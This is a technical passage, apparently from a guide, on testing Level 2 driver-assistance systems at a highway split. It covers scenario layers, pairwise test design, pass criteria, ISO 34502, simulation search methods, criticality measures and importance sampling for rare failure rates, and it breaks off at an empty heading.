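People can easily leave something out when they describe a road from memory. PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated highway driving, developed a six-layer checklist. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to city streets.

| Layer | Contents | At the Y split |
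|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Road shape, surface, markings, signs | Curve radius, lane lines, exit signs |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, lamps | Barrier and crash attenuator |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | Traffic cones between the lanes |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people, animals | The car under test and any car ahead |
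| 5. Environment | Weather, light, wet or icy road | Low sun |
| 6. Digital information | Signal states, messages between vehicles | An electronic sign closing one branch |

The same problem, such as a hard-to-see lane marking, can belong to different layers. A worn marking is in layer 1, a marking covered by dirt throughout the test is in layer 3, and a marking that falling snow covers during the test is in layer 4. Earlier versions of the model put markings in layer 2, so anyone combining scenario collections should check which version each one follows.

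The layers also show which details a test can omit. A test of path planning alone may need only the road and the traffic in the simulator, but a test of lane detection also needs realistic light and roadside objects.

Route instructions do not fit easily into any layer, because the model covers the surroundings but not drivers' goals. Where the road splits, the right path depends on the destination, so testers have to record the route separately, along with the software and map versions.

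### Triggering conditions

The next decision is what to vary. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although no part is broken, and testers who use it look for triggering conditions. At the Y split, the chain of events might be:

1. Low sun shines on a worn lane line (the triggering condition).
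2. The lane detector cannot find pale lines in glare (the functional insufficiency).
3. The software takes the far edge of the gore area for the edge of the lane (the wrong output).
4. The car steers towards the barrier (the hazardous behaviour).

The weakness in step 2 can also be a gap in the specification. For example, the engineers may never have decided what the car should do when one lane widens into two.

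Evidence from prototypes suggests that such weaknesses, called insufficiencies, cause more trouble than faults do. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, in which automated test cars in California returned to manual control. Insufficiencies caused five times as many of these disengagements as faults did.

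The team also watched just over ten hours of road-test footage, in 32 videos covering systems from nine brands. They found 71 situations in which a system's output was wrong, and judged 62 of them (87%) safety-critical. They sorted the errors into 16 types. Several could occur at a split, including a wrong map, a misread lane marking, a wrong estimate of where the car can drive, and an unsafe planned path.

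The 87% is a judgement about what could have happened if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. Some of the videos came from the developers, who may have chosen favourable drives, and the companies' written reports varied in detail. Most importantly for testers, Fu and colleagues could rarely identify the triggering condition from outside the car, so their list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to which light, markings or traffic will cause it. The data are also five years old and mostly from prototypes, although some videos showed Tesla's FSD Beta.

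### Six parameters and 25 tests

For the Y split, a tester could choose these parameters and values:

| Parameter | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 |
| Curve radius (m) | 200 | 300 | 450 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Line contrast, compared with fresh paint | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Angle between the car's heading and a low sun | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
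| Lead vehicle | None | Car going right | Car going left | Truck going right | Car switching branch late |
| Route instruction | Right | Left | None | Right, given 200 m before the split | Changes from left to right 200 m before the split |

The contrast value applies only to the line between the car's lane and the gore. The line on the far side of the gore stays fresh, as in Mountain View.

Testing every combination would require 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. At 30 seconds each, they would take 130 hours of simulated driving, which is practical on several computers. On a track, at ten minutes per run, they would take about 2,600 hours.

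A much smaller set can include every pair of values, such as the highest speed with the tightest curve. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 375 in total. Each test contains 15 of them, so the minimum is 375 ÷ 15 = 25 tests. To reach that minimum, let i and j each run from 0 to 4, and give the six parameters, in the order of the table, the values numbered

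i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j, i + 4j

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. For i = 2 and j = 3, the numbers are 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. The car therefore drives at 25 metres per second into a 700-metre curve with fresh lines and the sun at 90 degrees, behind a car going right, and its route changes from left to right 200 metres before the split. On a track, all 25 tests would take about four hours.

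These tests will trigger any failure that depends on just two of the chosen values. For example, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R to follow a curve of radius R at speed v. At 30 metres per second on the 200-metre curve, that is 4.5 metres per second squared. A car whose steering can manage only 3 will run wide unless it slows down.

The 25 tests can miss a failure that needs three particular values, because they contain only 500 of the 2,500 combinations of three values, or one in five. For Mountain View, the NTSB's staff suspected a combination of faded lines, bright sun and the car ahead. Only one of the 25 tests has both the palest line and the sun straight ahead. Its lead car goes right, so the car under test could follow it safely round the curve and pass. The tester would not see what happens in those conditions when the lead car goes left.

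A set of 125 tests can cover every combination of three values, and a simulator can run them in about an hour. It makes sense to cover these triples, or every full combination, in simulation and keep the 25 tests that cover pairs for the track.

A set of combinations cannot reveal a failure that depends on a parameter missing from the table, such as whether the road is wet. It can also miss a failure that occurs only between two chosen values, or only in some runs of the same test. Tests that cover all pairs of values in the table may therefore still leave out conditions that occur on the road. Menzel and colleagues point out that methods of this kind provide no meaningful measure of test coverage.

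When a test fails, the tester still has to find out which values mattered. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of scenarios, each adding a single element, such as rain or another car, to the one before it. If the simpler scenario passes and the next one fails, the added element is the likely trigger.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Testers should set the criteria before the first run, so that the results can't influence them. According to Menzel and colleagues, ISO 26262 requires each test case to state the expected behaviour, including acceptable variations. At the Y split, the criteria could be:

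| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance from tyre to lane line | At least 0.2 m | The tyre touches the line |
| Warning, if the car cannot follow the lane | At least 4 s before the tyre would reach the line | Later, or none |
| Branch taken | The one on the route or, without a route, the one its lane leads to | The other one |

These numbers are only examples. If the distance were between 0 and 0.2 metres, more runs would be needed. Taking the wrong branch while staying in lane is a navigation error, so it should not count the same as heading for the barrier.

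A car that goes straight where its lane curves moves sideways, relative to the lane, by about s²/2R after s metres. With 0.85 metres to spare, it reaches the line after √(1.7R) metres, which is 18 metres on the tightest curve in the table and 41 metres on the gentlest. That takes between 0.6 and 2.1 seconds, depending on the speed. A four-second warning therefore has to come before the curve begins, so the software must detect in advance that it cannot determine where the lane goes.

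Comfort needs criteria separate from those for collisions. Ji and colleagues counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours in tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Of these, 1,143 were jerky or abrupt movements and only 179 were collisions, so a single total would have hidden the collisions. Combining measures can still help. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes research that used 26 measures of driving quality together to detect failures.

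### The ISO 34502 process

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out a complete test process in ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022). Its steps are to:

1. set safety objectives;
2. define the relevant range of scenarios;
3. identify risk factors and the critical scenarios that contain them;
4. choose test scenarios that cover the range;
5. fix the parameter values and assign each test to a simulator, a track or a road;
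6. run the tests;
7. evaluate the results as a whole.

An objective can be a maximum rate, such as no critical behaviour in a given number of hours. It can also be a comparison, such as preventing every crash that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

The standard groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in traffic, perception or vehicle control. Of the six parameters above, the lead vehicle is a traffic problem, contrast and sun affect perception, and speed and radius affect control. The route instruction doesn't fit well in any of these groups, which is another reason to list it separately.

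ISO defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated system prevents it, so a run in which the driver grabs the wheel just in time is still hazardous. This definition is useful for Level 2 tests because a skilled test driver can make a poor system look safe.

However, ISO 34502 was written for automated driving systems, which start at Level 3, not for Level 2, and it covers only limited-access highways. It also excludes misuse and the interface between car and driver. A carmaker could follow the whole process for the Y split without checking whether a distracted driver would notice the warning.

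### Writing the scenario in standard files

Two file formats let different simulators run the same test. OpenDRIVE describes the road, including its shape, lanes and signals, and OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on it. An OpenSCENARIO file refers to the road file, lists the vehicles and contains a "storyboard" of actions and the conditions that start them, for example "when the car is 200 metres from the split, the lead car changes lanes".

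The Y split needs five road files, one for each curve radius, while speed and the lead vehicle can be changed in the scenario file. Worn paint usually requires changes to the simulator's graphics as well.

OpenSCENARIO originally described only concrete scenarios. According to Neurohr and colleagues, version 1.1 of its XML format added logical scenarios but did not standardise relations between parameters, such as a rule that the lead car must be slower than the car behind. Without such rules, a program that picks values at random can produce impossible tests, so testers must add their own checks. A separate OpenSCENARIO language, released in 2022, lets testers state the conditions a run must meet, and software fills in the details.

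*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) notes that OpenSCENARIO had no driver model at the time. For a Level 2 test, someone has to decide separately whether and when the simulated driver reacts.

### Crashes, experts and recorded traffic

| Source of scenarios | Main strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports and complaints | The failures really happened | Ordinary driving, and failures that nobody reported |
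| Expert analysis | Can include hazards that have not yet caused a crash | Anything the experts do not think of |
| Recorded traffic | Realistic speeds, gaps and movements | Rare and dangerous events |

Crash reports are also limited because they reflect the system that crashed. When Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems through identical simulated traffic, one detected a crossing cyclist only after the cyclist had passed, while another detected the cyclist earlier. A scenario that causes one maker's car to fail may be easy for another's, and most public reports on city junctions concern Tesla. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also warns that scenarios from crash reports and regulations often overemphasise rare cases. A fix for the Y split could make the car brake at every harmless exit, and testing only on crash scenarios would not reveal the problem.

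Experts tend to start from rules, but Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) note in *TRACE* that rule-based methods miss some of the dangerous ways people break those rules. Recordings include rule-breaking but few crashes. They can still supply useful scenarios. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, contains concrete scenarios from real highway traffic, selected to match a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

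The three sources work best together. For the Y split, the crash provides the road layout and the failure, and recordings show how fast people drive there and how often they switch branches late. Experts can then add an outdated map or a left-hand exit.

### Scenarios written by language models

Several research groups now use language models to turn crash reports into simulations. The models extract fixed facts well but are less reliable on where vehicles were and what they did.

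In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) gave a small model the text and sketches from US crash reports and compared its output with hand-written answers for 50 cases. The model was always right about the weather, time of day and road, and 97–98% accurate on the vehicles' behaviour and the traffic rules they broke. Ji and colleagues used only the text of Californian reports on automated test cars. Their model counted the other road users correctly in 97% of cases, but was right about their positions in 88% and their actions in 90%. If position and action errors are independent, the model makes at least one of them in about one report in five. After the team corrected the errors by hand, 31 of 33 simulated scenarios matched the reports.

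Accuracy also depends on the road layout. *AccidentSim* (2025) reports that an earlier method, SoVAR, reconstructed 93% of scenarios at intersections but 73% at T-junctions.

Many crash reports never become tests. Salsabil and Elbaum started with 100 random US crash reports, retrieved the real road layout from OpenStreetMap, and used a model to estimate where each vehicle started. They ended with 52 simulations in which the crash happened within 5 metres of the reported place and with roughly the right points of impact. Seventeen of the other 48 reports dropped out because the software could not handle roads at different heights.

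In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) began with 2,295 of the mandatory crash reports on Level 3 to 5 systems. They removed reports with redacted narratives, which left 1,911, and then kept only those in which the vehicle was going straight or turning left or right. Of the remaining 235 reports, 91% described crashes at intersections. The second filter discards merges and lane changes, which are some of the most relevant movements at highway splits.

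In Parashar and Fan's final set, 17 of 20 scenarios matched the road type, movements and roadworks in the records. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model rewrote events to suit the simulator and, for one group of crashes whose records contained no useful narrative, made up a plausible one. A scenario altered or invented this way may still be a good test, but it is not evidence of a real failure.

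None of these systems is ready to reproduce the Y split. Salsabil and Elbaum's sample contained no Y-shaped junctions, and their software cannot yet reproduce an overpass. Safa and colleagues have templates only for straight roads, curves, intersections and T-junctions. An engineer would have to build the road by hand but could use a model to draft the list of parameters, with "not stated" for any the report omits. Filling those gaps with default values is risky because Safa and colleagues' software, for example, uses 10 metres per second when a report gives no speed, so it would test a highway crash like Houston's at 22 mph.

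## Searching for failures in simulation

The 25 tests of the Y split use values that the tester fixes in advance. A search instead uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so it runs more tests near the conditions where the car starts to fail. It can find failures only in the parts of the system that run during the test, so testers have to choose the set-up before the search method.

### What each set-up can expose

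| Set-up | What runs | Layout failures it can expose | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | The driving software, on recorded sensor data | A missed arrow, a wrong lane line, a bad plan | Errors that grow as the car drives on, because its steering can't change the recording |
| Planner-only simulation | Planning and control, with exact positions from the simulator | Bad gaps at merges, late lane changes, cut corners | Any misreading of lines, arrows or lights |
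| Full sensor simulation | All the driving software, on computer-drawn images | Following the wrong line into a gore area | Glare, dirt and wear that the graphics do not reproduce |
| Hardware in the loop | The software on the car's own computer, connected to a simulator | Late steering or braking caused by processing delays | Rare failures, because it usually runs no faster than real time |
| Reconstructed or generated scenes | All the driving software, on realistic images based on real drives | Failures that depend on the look of a real junction | Places far from the recorded path, and lane lines that a neural network invents or moves |

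A planner-only test cannot reveal that a car would misread a faded line, because the simulator gives the planner the line's exact position. It can still reveal faults in how the car handles a junction. *DynNPC* (2024) describes a simulated crash between two cars turning left from opposite directions. The car under test had predicted the other car's path badly, and its own steering was unsteady. In another run, the car turned left slowly with its wheels at a sharp angle and ended up on the yellow line, which pointed to a control problem.

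To reveal failures caused by misread lane markings, a simulator must produce images of the road. *LanEvil* (2024) connected openpilot to CARLA, an open-source simulator with 3D graphics, and added visual disturbances to the road. With simulated road damage, openpilot moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92% of the frames. For a 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane, 0.285 metres is about a third of the space on each side.

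Leaving out the sensors gives only a modest speed-up. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones and found the simple ones 1.8 to 4 times as fast. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is the hardest to scale up. A million half-minute runs would keep one test rig busy for almost a year, so it makes sense to save the rig for failures that a faster set-up has already found.

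### Single-network systems at junctions

A driving model can do well on replayed logs and still be unable to turn at a junction. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Southeast University and the carmaker Chery in China tested six single-network models on 269 turns from three simulators. The simulators rebuild scenes from real drives and are closed-loop, meaning that the model's steering determines what its camera shows next.

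Four of the models also had results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan based on a recorded frame, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of its turns. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, and none passed more than 68% in any of the simulators. Recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

The recordings contain only positions that a human driver reached, so they cannot show whether the model can recover from its own errors. To study this, Gao and colleagues started each turn in one simulator from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. Most models had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. As on real roads, one successful run is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a turn reliably.

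The team then changed the car's heading or position at the entry to turns that it normally completed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees made three of the models fail between a fifth and a third of these turns, but only when it was rotated towards a particular side. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the heading of the planned path fixed about half of the failed turns, whereas a correction of the same size in a random direction fixed very few. A tester with limited time should therefore try changes to the car's heading at the junction before tiny changes to its position.

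These are research models, and their pass rates do not apply to Tesla's or Mercedes-Benz's systems. The rates also depend heavily on the simulator. Five models, including one the team trained, passed 64% of the turns in the simulator their developers had used to train them or report results, and 36% in the other two simulators. A carmaker that reports results only from its own simulator may be overstating how well its system would do elsewhere.

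### Injecting perception errors

Testers can also alter the information that reaches the planner, which lets them study the effects of misreading without simulating a camera. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using a junction without traffic lights where the automated car had to find a gap between five vehicles that had right of way. They compared 8,695 ordinary runs with 9,661 runs in which they could inject one of six errors.

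| Injected error | Odds of a crash, compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| Missing a vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region on the side the traffic came from | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles rotated around the car, as if its camera were crooked | 2.5 times |
| Vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distance to the vehicles | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

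Roughly 1% of the ordinary runs had a crash, so even five times the odds means a crash in only about one run in 20. The sizes of these effects depend on how often the team injected each error and on its control software, which was deliberately simple and mainly looked for gaps. A different planner could be more sensitive to late information than to a missing car.

Nascimento and colleagues altered only the other vehicles, but the same method would work for lane lines. At the Y split, a tester could replace the right-hand line with the far edge of the gore area for half a second, then one second, then two. The results would show how long the error can last before the planner steers the car out of its lane. Finding out how often the camera makes that error requires sensor tests or recordings.

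### Where the roads come from

A search also needs roads to test the system on. Copying them from maps preserves the oddities of real junctions, but may omit the details that matter most here. *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis* (2022) notes that such methods have trouble reproducing exact lane structures. If a copy lacks a turn-only lane, for example, the simulation can't test how the system handles that lane.

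*FLYOVER* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) started with 39 real highway interchanges in Hangzhou, China. It sorted them into 21 layouts by which roads and ramps connect, and whether each ramp leaves or joins on the left or the right. It then varied the number of lanes and the radius and slope of the ramps. One interchange with four roads and four ramps would have had 207 million combinations, so *FLYOVER* covered pairs of values, as in the 25 tests of the Y split. This produced 1,443 interchanges.

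The collection includes ramps that branch off to the left, like the exit in Mountain View. But Zhou and colleagues used it to measure traffic flow and trucks' fuel consumption, so the number of driving failures it can reveal is still unknown.

Other generators assemble roads from templates. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides 242 templates for eight kinds of road, including forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and places where the number of lanes changes. The program prioritises the templates it has used least. In 24 hours it produced between 400 and 580 different networks, depending on their size, about 4% more than random assembly did. The paper lists only line markings, so a tester would have to add the arrows for a turn-only lane.

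*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020) also offers ramps and forks as building blocks. JunctionArt is more suitable for unusual city junctions. It can join three to seven roads at one junction and give them turn lanes, according to *Procedural Generation of High-Definition Road Networks for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*.

In *Complexity controllable road network generation for virtual testing of autonomous driving*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches. They took merges, diverges, T-junctions and crossroads from maps of Xi'an and assembled them into 4,500 networks with 15 levels of complexity. They rated each junction's complexity by counting the points where vehicles' paths merge, diverge or cross. More complex networks produced longer periods of uncomfortable driving. But this measure does not account for how hard the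 markings are to read. A simple highway split has only one diverging point, so it would rank among the easiest layouts, even though the Mountain View crash happened at a similar one.

### Roads that a search designs

A search can also change the shape of the road. The tool AsFault generates virtual roads and keeps altering them until a lane-keeping system drives out of its lane. It caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing, according to *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019).

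Later tools have competed on the same task. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) and *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024), each tool had three hours per run to find roads on which two driving programs would leave their lane. The numbers below are average failures per run.

| Year | Tool | How it generates roads | BeamNG.AI | Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
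| 2023 | CRAG | Combinations of lengths and curvatures | 43.3 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | RIGAA | Reinforcement learning and evolution | 30.3 | 4.2 |
| 2023 | WOGAN | Generative neural network | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| 2023 | EvoMBT | Model of possible road sequences | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | RoadSign | Search for several road features at once | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | Spirale | Search | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | OptAngle | Search over the angles between road segments | 167.2 | 3.0 |
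| 2024 | AmbieGenVAE | Evolution, using a neural network's compact description of roads | 48.8 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | CRAG | Combinations plus search | 41.2 | 16.8 |

The two driving programs were tested under different conditions, so their columns do not show which one drives better. BeamNG.AI, which has exact information about the whole road, drove at up to 70 km/h, and a failure counted only if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. Dave-2, which steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h, and a failure counted if 10% of the car was outside the lane.

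BeamNG.AI cannot misread a lane line, so its failures are like running wide on a tight ramp. Only Dave-2 could fail because of what its camera showed. A tool that does well against BeamNG.AI may therefore be poor at finding perception errors, as OptAngle's results suggest.

More recently, the organisers have turned to saving time on existing tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools that order lane-keeping tests so that failures come early. RoadFury, the most effective, reached the first failure after an average of 52 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 seconds for a random order. This could help a carmaker recheck its software after every update, but it adds no new road layouts.

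### What lane-keeping tests leave out

These competitions used flat two-lane roads that could not cross themselves, so they had no junctions. The 2023 edition also used only sunny weather. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a similar set-up as typical for Level 2 lane keeping, with one- or two-lane roads that vary in length, curvature and number of turns.

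Tests on a road with no branches are relevant to interchanges where the curve is the hard part, because a car that runs wide on a sharp curve in simulation may do the same on a ramp. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four single-network systems in CARLA and found that they left the road or hit roadside objects mainly on sharp turns. But these tests cannot show whether the car follows the correct line where the road splits, obeys a turn arrow or gives way.

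Gao and colleagues found that, in one simulator, four models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. Openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for junction turns, passed 19%, 11% and 3% of the turns in the three simulators. After the team retrained 5% of the model's parameters, partly on situations that its own driving had created, these rates rose to 76%, 56% and 47%. A good lane-keeping model is thus a useful starting point for a junction system, but good lane keeping is weak evidence that a model can already handle junctions.

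### One search loop, step by step

The loop in Sorokin and colleagues' SimFusion is a typical evolutionary search, meaning that it keeps the most promising scenarios and alters them. Applied to the Y split, it could work like this:

1. **Sample.** Choose 20 scenarios with different speeds, curve radii, line contrasts and sun angles. Latin hypercube sampling divides each range into 20 equal parts and uses every part once, so the scenarios do not bunch together.
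2. **Run.** Simulate each scenario for 30 seconds.
3. **Score.** Record the smallest distance between a tyre and the lane line. This is the criticality measure, and it becomes negative when the tyre crosses the line.
4. **Select.** Pick a few scenarios at random and keep the one with the lowest score as a parent. Repeat to get more parents.
5. **Alter.** Mix the values of two parents, then change some of them slightly.
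6. **Repeat.** Run and score the new scenarios, save all the results, choose which scenarios to continue with, and go back to step 4 until the time runs out.

Suppose one parent has a speed of 24 metres per second, a radius of 300 metres and 30% contrast, and the car stays 0.25 metres from the line. A second parent has a speed of 28 metres per second, a radius of 600 metres and 15% contrast, and the car stays 0.15 metres from the line. Mixing them could give 27 metres per second, 330 metres and 17%. If the car now crosses the line by 0.1 metres, the search has found a failure that neither parent produced, and the next round will explore nearby values.

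SimFusion chooses between a simple and a detailed simulator before each run. It first runs a set of scenarios in both, then trains a program to predict when they will give the same result on whether the car fails. During the search, it uses the simple simulator for scenarios where the results will probably match and the detailed one for the rest. For the Y split, this would work only if the training scenarios included faded lines, because the car cannot misread them in the simple simulator.

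### Choosing a criticality measure

The search follows whatever the measure rewards, so each kind of failure needs its own.

| Failure | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Steering into a gore area | Smallest distance from tyre to lane line |
| Misjudging a merge | Shortest time to collision: the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing |
| Pulling out in front of crossing traffic | Time between one car leaving the shared space and the other reaching it |
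| Setting off at a red light | Seconds of red remaining when the car crosses the stop line |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane | Distance from the junction when the car left that lane, or zero if it never did |

Many research tools use time to collision or the distance to the nearest vehicle to guide their search. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, for example, has a time to collision of two seconds. Neither measure would guide a search towards a car that goes straight from a turn-only lane across an empty junction. In nine out of ten of the failed turns that Gao and colleagues recorded, the car left the road, stalled or never turned, without hitting another vehicle.

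A pass-or-fail score is also a poor guide for the search, because a car that almost failed gets the same score as one that was never close. A better measure is the car's distance from the junction when it left the turn-only lane. If it left 80 metres before the junction in one run and 15 metres before it in another, the search can try more scenarios like the second.

A search that rewards only small distances to other vehicles could collect many close passes without finding real failures. When Nascimento and colleagues gave the car wrong distances to other vehicles, it passed closer to them, but the increase in crashes was not statistically significant. Testers should report failures separately from the scores used to find them.

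### Random, evolutionary, learned and surrogate search

Random search draws every scenario without regard to earlier results. Reinforcement learning trains a program to change the scenario, rewarding it when, for example, the car comes closer to the edge of its lane. Surrogate search trains a model to predict how a run will end, then simulates only the scenarios that seem most likely to produce a failure.

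| Comparison | Result | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AsFault) and random | Up to twice as many lane departures with evolution | Lane keeping |
| Reinforcement learning with evolution (RIGAA) and combinations (CRAG) | 30.3 and 43.3 failures | Lane keeping with BeamNG.AI |
| Surrogate (DreamTest) and random | 10.2 and fewer than one new failure | Simulated parking |
| SimFusion and evolution with a surrogate | 1.6 times as many failures with SimFusion | Emergency braking, cut-ins and lane changes |

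The advantage over random testing was largest for the surrogate. *DreamTest* (2026) also found 7.7 new failures with DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, while random testing again found fewer than one. Most random tests find no failure when failures are this rare. There is less room to improve on random testing when the car fails on a large share of roads, as BeamNG.AI did on almost half of OptAngle's roads.

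SimFusion also found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. All these counts include only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Predicting whether two simulators agree may be easier than predicting what the car will do, which depends on perception, planning and control together. The method needs paired runs for training, and a new software version might require new ones.

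These results don't establish a best method for junctions. The tasks contain no turn-only lanes or highway splits, and *DreamTest* found that no search algorithm was best in every environment. RIGAA's result also doesn't distinguish the effect of reinforcement learning from that of evolution. A tester should start with random search, give any other method the same computing time, and switch only if that method finds more distinct failures.

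### Removing duplicate and unrealistic failures

A search tends to find the same failure repeatedly because each success leads it to try similar scenarios. In 2024, the tool OptAngle found far more failures with BeamNG.AI than competing tools did, but those failures were the least varied, and it ranked last overall.

Biagiola and Klikovits measured how varied the failures were by describing the road and the car's movement from 30 metres before each failure to 30 metres after it. They grouped similar failures automatically. For complex layouts, a tester should also separate failures by manoeuvre and by the step that went wrong. Fifty runs in which the car follows the far edge of the gore may all need the same fix, but a single run in which it turns too late needs a different one.

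Automatic filters for duplicate road networks can also remove networks that differ. RoadGen treats two networks as duplicates if they connect the same kinds of road in the same way. But it uses one category, "fork", for both roads that split and roads that join, and it ignores the direction of travel. It could therefore discard a merge as a duplicate of a diverge.

Simulated failures can be unrealistic for several reasons. The road may be impossible. Nearly half of the roads WOGAN generated in 2023 broke the competition's rules, for example by crossing themselves or bending too sharply. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by taking ramp radii and slopes from Chinese design regulations. In other cases, the script forces the crash. Safa and colleagues reproduced a T-junction crash in which the brakes had failed, so the scenario made the car enter the junction. Such a run matches the crash report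 but can't show whether the software would have stopped the car.

The scoring can also be wrong. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulators, it marked 11% of the turns in recorded human drives as failures for leaving the road. Some of the models' failures in that simulator may also be scoring errors, caused by an inaccurate road edge, for example.

Before sending a failure to engineers, a tester can:

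1. run the scenario again several times, to see whether the failure recurs;
2. check the road against design rules, but keep any oddity that exists on a real road;
3. drive a recorded or simulated human through it, to see whether a competent driver could pass;
4. repeat it in a different simulator;
5. group it with similar failures and keep the least extreme example of each group.

The least extreme failure is useful because it is closest to ordinary driving. A car that leaves its lane at 25 metres per second with 50% contrast is more worrying than one that does so only at 30 metres per second with 10% contrast. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, because the other may lack the relevant detail. A track test may be needed to check.

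### Estimating a rare failure rate

The share of tests that fail in a search does not measure how often failures occur on the road. BeamNG.AI failed in 46% of OptAngle's tests because OptAngle is designed to find roads that cause failures. To estimate a real failure rate, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic and how often their method selects it.

Suppose that a car fails on one in 10,000 passes through a highway split. A driver who passes ten splits a day would experience this about once every three years. With plain sampling, testers draw scenarios as often as they occur in traffic and count the failures. For a true rate p and N independent runs, the relative error (the standard error divided by p) is

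√((1 − p) / (pN)).

For p = 0.0001 and an error of 10%, N is about 1,000,000. At 30 seconds each, those runs would take more than 8,000 hours of simulated driving.

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, and g(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

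where the sum covers all N runs, and I is 1 if the car failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio f/g is the weight of the run. If the tests include a scenario 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each failure in it counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

If one run in ten fails under the altered sampling, and all failures have the same weight, 0.001, the relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × N)). It falls to 10% after 900 runs, which would take seven and a half hours.

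Real weights vary, and the required number of runs rises with them. For a relative error δ it is approximately

N = ((1 + c²)/q − 1) / δ²

where q is the share of test runs that fail, and c is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their average. Equal weights mean that c = 0, which gives the 900 runs.

A tester might concentrate on low sun and worn lines at the Y split even though these conditions cause only half of the real failures, and late route changes in good light cause the other half. The altered sampling still makes one run in ten fail, but only one run in 1,000 fails because of a late route change. Each of these route-change failures has a weight of 0.05, about 100 times that of the others, so the tester now needs about 25,000 runs.

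Stopping after 900 runs would be misleading, because there is a 41% chance that none of them would contain a failure due to a late route change. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, but the calculated error would still be close to 10%, so nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. Even a million runs would not correct the estimate if the sampling never selected late route changes.

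Testers can limit this risk by drawing some of the scenarios, perhaps a fifth, at their real frequencies, which would keep any weight from exceeding five. They should also check whether a few heavily weighted failures make up most of the estimate and, if so, simulate more scenarios similar to those.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on f. If low sun on worn lines is twice as common as the tester assumed, the part of the failure rate that it causes is also twice as high as estimated. Carmakers can measure these frequencies from their own cars' recordings. Outsiders have to rely on traffic counts, weather data and public recordings, so they should repeat the calculation with several plausible values and report the range.

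## Testing whether the driver can step in

A Level 2 system is allowed to make mistakes because its maker relies on the driver to correct them. That works only if an attentive driver can notice and correct a mistake before the car hits something. So when a car leaves its lane in simulation, the tester also has to find out how much time a driver would have to correct the mistake, and whether real drivers can do so in that time.

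In investigation PE25012, NHTSA is looking at whether some of FSD's manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come unexpectedly. It will assess what warning drivers got and how much time they had to respond. Telling drivers to pay attention cannot make a manoeuvre safe if it is too sudden for anyone to correct.

### How much time there is

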